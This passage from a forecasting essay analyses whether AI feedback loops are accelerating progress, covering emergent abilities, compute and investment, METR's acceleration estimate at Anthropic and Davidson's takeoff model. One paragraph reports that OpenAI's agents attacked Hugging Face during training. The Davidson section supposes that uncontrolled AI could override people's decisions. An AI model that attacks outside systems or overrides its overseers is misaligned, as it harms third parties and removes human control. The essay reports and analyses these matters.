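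In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo traced most of these jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported cases appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Suppose a correct answer has ten digits and the model's errors are independent. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement looked smooth.

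A smoother score helps a forecaster anticipate a jump in usefulness but doesn't remove it, because a payment with one wrong digit in the account number still won't reach the right account. To predict when AI will become useful for such work, a forecaster needs to know both the smooth trend and the accuracy the work requires, and people often discover the required accuracy only after AI has reached it.

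Later work suggests the choice of score doesn't explain every jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of each small model, varying only the random starting point. On some tasks, the copies tended either to succeed or to fail, with few in between, and larger models succeeded more often. So the chance of success can change smoothly with size while a developer who trains only one model of each size sees a sudden jump.

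Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the same effect in long tasks. They gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that models could fail only in carrying out the steps. Small gains in accuracy per step led to large gains in the number of steps a model could complete. Models also made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before each answer largely fixed it. A developer who adds such a fix could suddenly increase the length of task a model can complete without making it much better at any single step.

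The time horizon can also jump wherever longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones, as between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's suite. Similar ranges may exist among longer tasks, but nobody can find them without testing models on those tasks.

### How often other technologies have jumped

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common large jumps are. The research group AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, a single event delivered at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the group examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Another five clearly delivered between ten and a hundred years. In all, the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015,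 last substantially updated in 2020) counts 53 events that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

Dividing ten by 37 would greatly overstate the rate for technology in general, because the researchers started with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had big jumps. If a third of those held up under closer study, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the essay suggests that even this may be too high. Both counts cover long stretches of history, so the chance of such a jump in any given few years would be lower still.

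The AI Impacts measure also sets a very high bar for a technology already improving quickly. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. An overnight jump from a 16-hour horizon to a full work-year would equal only 28 months of progress, far too little to count even among the five smaller clear jumps. So the low base rate is a reason to doubt a jump worth decades of AI progress, but it gives little reason to doubt one worth two or three years.

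## The loop through money and chips, and its limits

The feedback described so far could run on a fixed stock of chips. A slower loop adds to the stock. Companies earn revenue from better AI, spend it on chips, and use the chips to train even better AI. AI companies have grown this way for years, so a trend line fitted to those years already includes the loop's effect. Anyone who extends the line assumes that spending and chip production will keep multiplying.

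### How money becomes a better model

A better model can raise revenue within months. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* by Benjamin Todd, Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year. Todd doubts that this growth can last, because there isn't enough compute to serve so much demand.

AI companies can order chips before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors supply most of these companies' budgets, based on the revenue they expect. This shortens the delay, but if investors lose confidence, the loop could weaken while AI is still improving.

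Turning an order into a working data centre can take years. *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026), an article from Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Google's parent company Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, about four and a half times its planned capital spending for 2026. Oracle will need until the end of its 2028 fiscal year to bring its data centres above 10 gigawatts. Training and testing a model on the new machines takes further months. One cycle of the loop therefore probably takes two years or more if it requires new construction, though a laboratory that rents existing chips can complete it faster.

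The figures for each stage differ in quality:

| Quantity | Growth | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of frontier AI companies, without Google's Gemini | 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, 8× annualized in early 2026 | Mostly private companies' figures, unaudited |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | 1.84× in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Quarterly company results, unaudited |
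| World stock of AI chips | 3.3× a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4–5× a year since 2010 | Epoch AI's estimate, with few data after 2024 |

More reliable revenue figures should be available soon. Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering in the last week of October 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and prospectuses normally include audited annual accounts.

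### AI that helps to design chips

AI can also increase computing power by improving the chips themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that chip development has long had a feedback loop of this kind, since better chips run better chip-design tools. AI could strengthen this loop by doing more of the design work. But factories still have to manufacture each new design, and customers have to install the chips, so the effect on AI training comes years after the research.

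Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has automated the research. Its judgement is about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops it rates as more likely are also slower. A laboratory can replace software in weeks, while a new chip design takes years and a new factory usually takes longer. The software loop therefore matters most to a forecast for the next three years, even though Forethought considers it the least likely to sustain acceleration.

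### When the loops add up

A research loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still do so with help from investment. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to cover both, and progress then accelerates by itself if

core research loop + investment in training compute and data + investment in research compute > 1

Their estimates put the core loop at 0.56, so investment would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. If investment worked only through training compute, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise a laboratory's budget by about 7%. The budget would then have to roughly triple over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Frontier companies' revenue more than tripled in 2025 alone, so for the companies themselves the combined loops may already be past the threshold.

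That result is much less impressive than it sounds. Revenue also grew because more people tried AI products, as some would have done without better models, and because Anthropic took customers from its rivals. The formula also assumes that a bigger budget buys proportionally more chips, but when every laboratory wants more chips at once, prices rise instead. Todd reports that the price of renting compute, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% over four months in early 2026.

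The link from AI capability to output is still weak in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three years. AI companies can grow much faster than their customers for a while, but spending by those customers must eventually cover the cost of the chips.

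*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which AI helps with research in each sector, and higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In one simulation where AI does all software research, output becomes infinite within six years even though AI does only 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

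Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simpler version of the threshold. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, growth would explode once that share reached 13%. At 8%, long-run growth would double. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating a task in final goods production, because chip research has historically run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research.

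The 13% threshold comes from a version of the model in which tasks that only people can do never hold back growth, an assumption that favours an explosion. The column treats such bottlenecks as important, though it suggests that fast enough automation could overcome them, and it adds that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. The 13% is therefore a poor milestone for a forecast. It is more useful to know that the loops reinforce one another, so finding the software loop too weak on its own does not rule out an explosion.

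### Why compute cannot keep multiplying

If computing power gets 30% cheaper each year, as it used to, keeping the stock of AI chips growing 3.3-fold a year requires spending to grow about 2.3-fold a year (3.3 × 0.7). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. That is about 2.4% of the US economy, which The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* puts at $30 trillion, though the companies spend part of the money abroad. If this spending grew 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about $20 trillion in 2030 and exceed the whole US economy in 2031. Even at the latest growth rate of 84% a year, it would be more than a quarter of the economy by 2030.

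So growth in spending must slow, but forecasters have been poor at predicting when. In 2024, Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, wrote that the world's AI hardware costs could exceed $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. Bank of America now estimates that the largest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because capital spending includes buildings and equipment for other purposes. Still, anyone who used the earlier figure to predict a compute shortage would probably have expected it years too early.

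Bank of America's figure nevertheless implies a slowdown. It would be about 1.6 times the four companies' 2026 spending. That would buy 2.3 times as much computing power if prices fall by 30%, but only 1.6 times as much if prices don't fall. Other buyers could make up some of the difference. SpaceX plans to increase its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting.

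Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together now spend more than they bring in. In the third quarter of 2025, they had $36.4 billion left after running costs and capital spending, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short, Finance.ua reports. They now depend more on outside money. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet plans to raise another $85 billion by selling shares. Investors reacted badly to the third-quarter results, and the four biggest spenders lost about $900 billion in market value, even though demand was strong. Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year and Amazon's had risen 39%. Investors may therefore limit AI spending well before it approaches the size of the economy. Oracle already expects its capital spending to fall in fiscal 2029.

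Companies also can't buy computing power faster than suppliers can deliver it. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside providers delivered data-centre capacity late. Electricity is also a constraint. One gigawatt supplies about 750,000 American homes, and Oracle alone plans to add seven gigawatts within a few years. AI chips need fast memory packaged beside the processor, so a memory shortage limits the number of finished chips even if factories can make enough processors.

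Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, less than half of what the four largest spenders invested in the third quarter of 2026.

### How much a compute slowdown delays longer tasks

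Whitfill and colleagues base their estimates of how slower compute growth delays time-horizon milestones on three assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments, with no separate contribution from researchers, human or AI. Compute for experiments grows in step with compute for training. If compute growth halves, progress in algorithms then halves too after a short adjustment, and so does growth in the time horizon:

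future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Here "growth" means growth on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the developers used the same algorithms at different sizes, so the comparison isolates the effect of training compute. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted well (R² = 0.91), although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how well developers had balanced model size and training data raised R² to 0.95. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence.

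The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecast, as the press reported it in September 2025. Under that forecast, compute stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |

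Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays get longer, and the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two.

The assumption about researchers matters most for feedback. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute to progress, and halving compute growth then slowed growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But that version keeps the number of researchers growing at its old rate, so it leaves out a large increase in AI labour, which could offset much more of the slowdown if AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments.

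The study's dates are also outdated, because it starts from the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 and time horizons have since grown faster. The slowdown would have little effect on milestones that AI reaches before 2028, so the delays in the table would probably be shorter as well. The study's rule linking compute growth to the trend is its more lasting contribution, because forecasters can apply it to newer spending plans.

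### When research feedback only holds the old line

A simple example shows why AI's help with research may fail to push progress above the trend. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold. If compute growth drops to twofold, effective compute grows only sixfold, and the trend slows to

log 6 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.66

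or about two-thirds of its former pace. A time horizon that used to double every four months now takes six. To restore the old trend, algorithms would have to become 7.5 times as efficient every year, since 2 × 7.5 = 15.

To go from threefold to 7.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress must run 1.8 times as fast. If its pace rises with the square root of research labour, AI has to make researchers about 3.4 times as productive. A laboratory could achieve this and its time-horizon chart could still continue exactly as before. Without AI's help, progress would have slowed by a third, but someone looking only at the chart might conclude that the help had made no difference.

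These rates are illustrative, and the rate for algorithms is especially uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that agree fairly well: Epoch AI estimates 2.8-fold a year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues find about threefold, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses fourfold. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to derive the 3.5-fold estimate for the whole process of building a model, and its 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

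*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an *existing* level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and learn from the models that reached that level first, so the 60-fold figure doesn't measure how fast the leading laboratories' algorithms improve.

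With compute growth again falling from fivefold to twofold, the example changes as follows:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Pace after the slowdown | Yearly gain needed to restore the trend | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 55% | 3.75× | 11× |
| 3× | 66% | 7.5× | 3.4× |
| 4× | 69% | 10× | 2.8× |
| 10× | 77% | 25× | 2× |

The faster algorithms already improve, the less a compute slowdown matters and the less extra help from AI it takes to offset it.

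This arithmetic assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old pace when compute growth slows, which may be too optimistic. New algorithms have mostly helped large training runs, and MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that improvements that work equally well at every scale account for less than a tenth of the efficiency gain at the largest scale. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the threefold yearly gain would fall to 1.6-fold and the whole trend would slow to 43% of its former pace. Restoring the former pace would then require algorithmic progress more than four times as fast as that slower rate, and a labour uplift of about 18.

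Companies can also stop training even when they have the money and chips to continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

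Trends fitted to earlier years don't account for such pauses. A single two-week pause hardly matters when time horizons double every four months, because it delays later milestones by only about two weeks. Repeated pauses would matter more because they would lower the average pace of progress. They would also interrupt the research loop if companies stopped using their best models internally.

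## Whether the trend has already bent

The best AI models began to improve faster around 2024, largely because developers had found a new way to train them. Evidence for a second speedup, caused by AI's help with research, is newer and comes mainly from one company, Anthropic.

### Telling a bend from noise

To show that feedback has bent a trend, a forecaster has to find a lasting change in slope that is too large to be due to chance. The forecaster must then trace it to AI's help with research rather than to extra compute or a new training method.

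Short stretches of data are rarely enough to tell whether a trend has bent. Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year on an index like the ECI, and individual models typically land about 2 points above or below the trend line. With eight models spread over a year, the margin of error on the slope is about 4 points a year, so a doubling to 28 would stand out. With four models spread over three months, the margin is about 21 points a year, and an apparent doubling could easily be chance.

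Choosing the date of the bend after looking at the data makes the problem worse, because almost any noisy series has a stretch that looks steep. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It fits several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit.

A total can also start growing faster when none of its parts does. Todd describes this effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. The frontier of AI capability would bend in the same way if a faster-improving developer took the lead, so it matters whether a trend covers one developer or all of them.

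The cause is harder to establish than the slope, since laboratories added compute, staff, new methods and AI assistance in the same years. Timing is one clue, because a new training method should steepen the line soon after developers adopt it, while AI assistance should steepen it gradually as researchers hand over more of their work.

### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

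Growth in time horizons has also sped up. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first paper had already found faster growth among the 2024 models, but from only six data points. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite, removed flawed ones and published new estimates, in which time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction two months later lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This hardly changes the growth rate, because a 20% cut removes only a third of one doubling, and there had been about eight since the start of 2024.

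*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to the growth of *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a developer lets a model attempt many problems and rewards it for good answers. While RL uses only a small share of training compute, a developer can increase RL compute much faster than it can buy chips. Suppose RL starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while the total doubles. RL's share would be 5% after six months, 25% after a year and 125% after eighteen months. Because the share can't exceed 100%, RL's growth must slow to the pace of the total before then.

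The essay therefore expected time horizons to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If it is right about the cause, the 2024 bend is not evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. A forecaster who extends the steeper line assumes that RL will keep producing gains at the old rate or that something else, such as AI's help with research, will replace it. The slowdown was not yet visible in Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, where the best ECI score kept rising by about 14 points a year.

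METR's chart can no longer show whether a second bend followed. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If horizons doubled every four months after February, they would have reached 48 hours by October. If they doubled every two months, they would have reached 192. METR's current tasks are too short to distinguish between these two rates.

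### What METR found at Anthropic

The main evidence for a second bend is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

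METR saw much more than outsiders normally do. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the material, which included benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in each area, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

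METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this judgement on all the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project shared it.

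The clearest public evidence that the trend has already bent upward is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Part of this evidence comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes that model's abilities and risks. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

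METR also looked for obstacles that could stop progress within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, and it sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current one. Thezvi's claim that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" is stronger than METR's, since an 11-week search may have missed some.

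A doubled slope also doesn't show that the research loop sustains itself. It may reflect a single change from one steady pace to a faster one, and a year of data is too little to tell whether the slope is still rising.

### How much of the change is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That leaves better algorithms and data, more staff, more compute for experiments, and AI's help with all of these. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

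The 80% is a share of the *increase* in pace, so it doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level. AI's additional help then multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. This is the result for other values:

| Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
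|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.13× | 1.23× | 1.3× |
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.67× | 2× |
| 3× | 1.5× | 2.14× | 3× |

METR's range of uncertainty about the pace is wide enough that the growth in AI's help could have sped up progress by 25% or could have more than doubled it.

The timing suggests that AI contributed less at first. The slope changed around October 2025, but by Anthropic's measure Claude led less than 1% of the company's research as late as February 2026. Claude's help with research it didn't lead could still have mattered, but a model's help takes months to appear in a finished successor. METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. On this account, Anthropic's progress first sped up mostly for other reasons, and AI's help has since become the main cause.

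Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Individual productivity gains also don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier to convert overall pace into labour uplift, even doubling the pace requires people to be about nine times as productive, so the poll doesn't contradict METR's estimate. But it adds little support, because respondents who overstated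 their gains threefold would give the same answer.

Redwood Research had earlier wanted an outside party to survey or interview Anthropic's staff, managers or leaders, especially employees who understand exactly what each measure of uplift means. METR's interviews come close to this, but the public cannot read them.

### Reasons the factor of two could be wrong

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion from the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

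Outsiders' lack of access to estimates of algorithmic progress is a particular problem. If larger training runs supplied half of past progress and still contribute at the same rate, a doubling of the overall pace means that algorithms now improve three times as fast. A laboratory can check this directly, and METR saw such figures, but outsiders have only the benchmark scores.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a plausible reason for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding the size of the total gains, although rivals could learn something even from that.

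METR disclosed other complications. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. None of this shows that the estimate is biased, but these complications matter more than usual because the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

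The result also depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave an acceleration anywhere from 1.1 times, which is almost none, to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4 rather than 1.9. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less reliable.

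METR's chart now rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace of about 15. METR lists an unusually low earlier growth rate among the ways it could be overestimating this acceleration. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was slow for temporary reasons, and its normal pace was really 20 points a year, the current pace would be 1.45 times the normal one.

Benchmarks also become less reliable as models approach perfect scores. The ECI's S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top, so going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts for about 18 times as much capability as going from 50% to 51%. Near the top, a few errors in the answer key or a little luck can greatly change a model's estimated capability. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

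The AECI also measures tasks with easily checked results, which reinforcement learning improves most directly. Progress on these tasks can overstate progress on real work. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. This gap wouldn't distort an estimate of acceleration if it stayed constant, but it would if AI developers had recently shifted effort toward checkable tasks.

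METR may instead be underestimating the acceleration if research becomes more automated in the coming months, and it saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. AECI growth has also at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects. A factor of about two is therefore a reasonable best guess, though the uncertainty ranges from a nearly negligible change to a tripling.

### What public models and other records show

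Thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but grants that publicly available models alone could support a different account, in which Anthropic's models made one jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at their old rate.

A jump can be mistaken for a steeper slope. Anthropic's earlier trend rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. By the company's calculation, Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it, within the normal scatter. Suppose that every later model had instead stayed 5.8 points above the old line and improved at the old rate. A straight line fitted to a year of evenly spaced models, with the jump in the middle, would then rise by about 22 points a year, an apparent 1.6-fold acceleration.

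METR's unreleased models make this explanation less likely, because their scores kept climbing steeply after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and concluded that the trend probably both jumped with Mythos and steepened afterward. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. A forecaster who accepts this reading should extrapolate using the 1.63 figure rather than the 1.9, because one jump gives no reason to expect another.

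The jump might come from model size, since dprkay's charts treat Mythos as a larger family of models than Opus. Larger models normally take more compute to train, but METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the overall change.

Public data for the whole industry also show little sign of a second bend. Epoch AI's index rose by a steady 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026, which include most of the period in which METR finds Anthropic speeding up. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic may have been catching up or pulling ahead while others kept their old pace, and the index excludes unreleased models. But the doubling of one company's trend is not enough by itself to justify doubling the forecast trend for the whole industry.

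Records of discoveries could provide a check independent of benchmarks. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Such records cover results that people value outside a test. They are less useful for judging how fast a laboratory is progressing internally, because companies keep many of their best algorithms secret. A rise in discoveries could also come from people putting more effort or money into the search.

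Naam, whose doubts about the feedback loop were discussed earlier, points to OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he reads as flat. If he is right, newer models are improving at well-specified tests without becoming much better at doing research. This evidence is more relevant to the feedback loop than a general benchmark is, since the loop depends on research ability. But it concerns OpenAI, and METR found that the gains at Anthropic come mainly from AI assisting people. A model can become a much better assistant while still failing the same research tasks on its own.

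### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic has its own reason to measure the change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. The company's statements have moved towards that figure over 2026:

| Date | Where Anthropic made the statement | What it said about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| April | On Claude Mythos Preview | "Well short of" causing a sustained doubling |
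| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below two |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times as fast |

The two versions of the August report differ more in tone than in their central figure. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of that version's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR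 also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had told the public it was less sure than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "Biological Anchors" report and now works at METR, went further after the November assessment. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she said that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

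Whether the threshold has been crossed depends partly on the baseline. METR's factor of two is relative to Anthropic's own pace in 2024–2025, while the August statement is relative to how fast the company would be going without AI. Converting the first measure to the second requires removing any speed-up that AI didn't cause and adding the speed-up AI was already providing in 2024–2025.

With METR's central figures, removing the other causes leaves a factor of 1.67. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% in 2024–2025, its total effect is now 1.67 × 1.1, or about 1.8. If the earlier speedup was 20%, the total is about two. METR's estimate therefore puts Anthropic close to the threshold on this comparison, and how much AI helped in 2024 could alone determine which side it falls on.

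McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may welcome faster progress, but crossing a threshold would invite closer scrutiny, so it isn't clear whether a high or a low figure would benefit the company more. A useful analysis for outsiders would include the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, which would show whether Anthropic's methods are improving as fast as its benchmark scores.

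## Forecasting models that build the feedback in

Some forecasters have replaced the trend line with a simulation in which AI does more of the research as it improves, so progress speeds up. METR's findings at Anthropic were the first serious test of these simulations. A speed-up as large and as early as the one METR found had been very unlikely in the most detailed simulation.

### Davidson's model of automation and compute

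Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind in 2023 for Open Philanthropy. His *Takeoff speeds report* starts from the same framework as Cotra's "Biological Anchors", in which someone trains AGI once effective compute reaches a required level. Davidson replaced the fixed rates of improvement in algorithms and chips with rates that depend on research spending, which rises as AGI draws near. He also modeled AI taking over part of the research before it can do all of it.

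The model measures automation by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" perform, weighted by what people earned doing those tasks in 2020. AI can readily perform a task if adapting the work to it would be profitable and would take less than a year for a firm that prioritized the change. The headline result is a forecast of ability, the time between AI that could automate 20% of these tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson expected actual adoption to take about ten years if developers could keep AI under control. If they couldn't, he expected AI's impact to arrive faster, because AI could override people's decisions about where to use it.

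His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year between those two points, and could grow 100-fold a year. Going from 20% to full automation would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at 100-fold growth. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened this period by a factor of about 2.5, so a transition that took three years would have taken seven or eight without it.

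Davidson's probabilities depend on where the clock starts and on how much compute AGI needs:

| Step from 20% to 100% | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research only | 10% | 30% | 70% |
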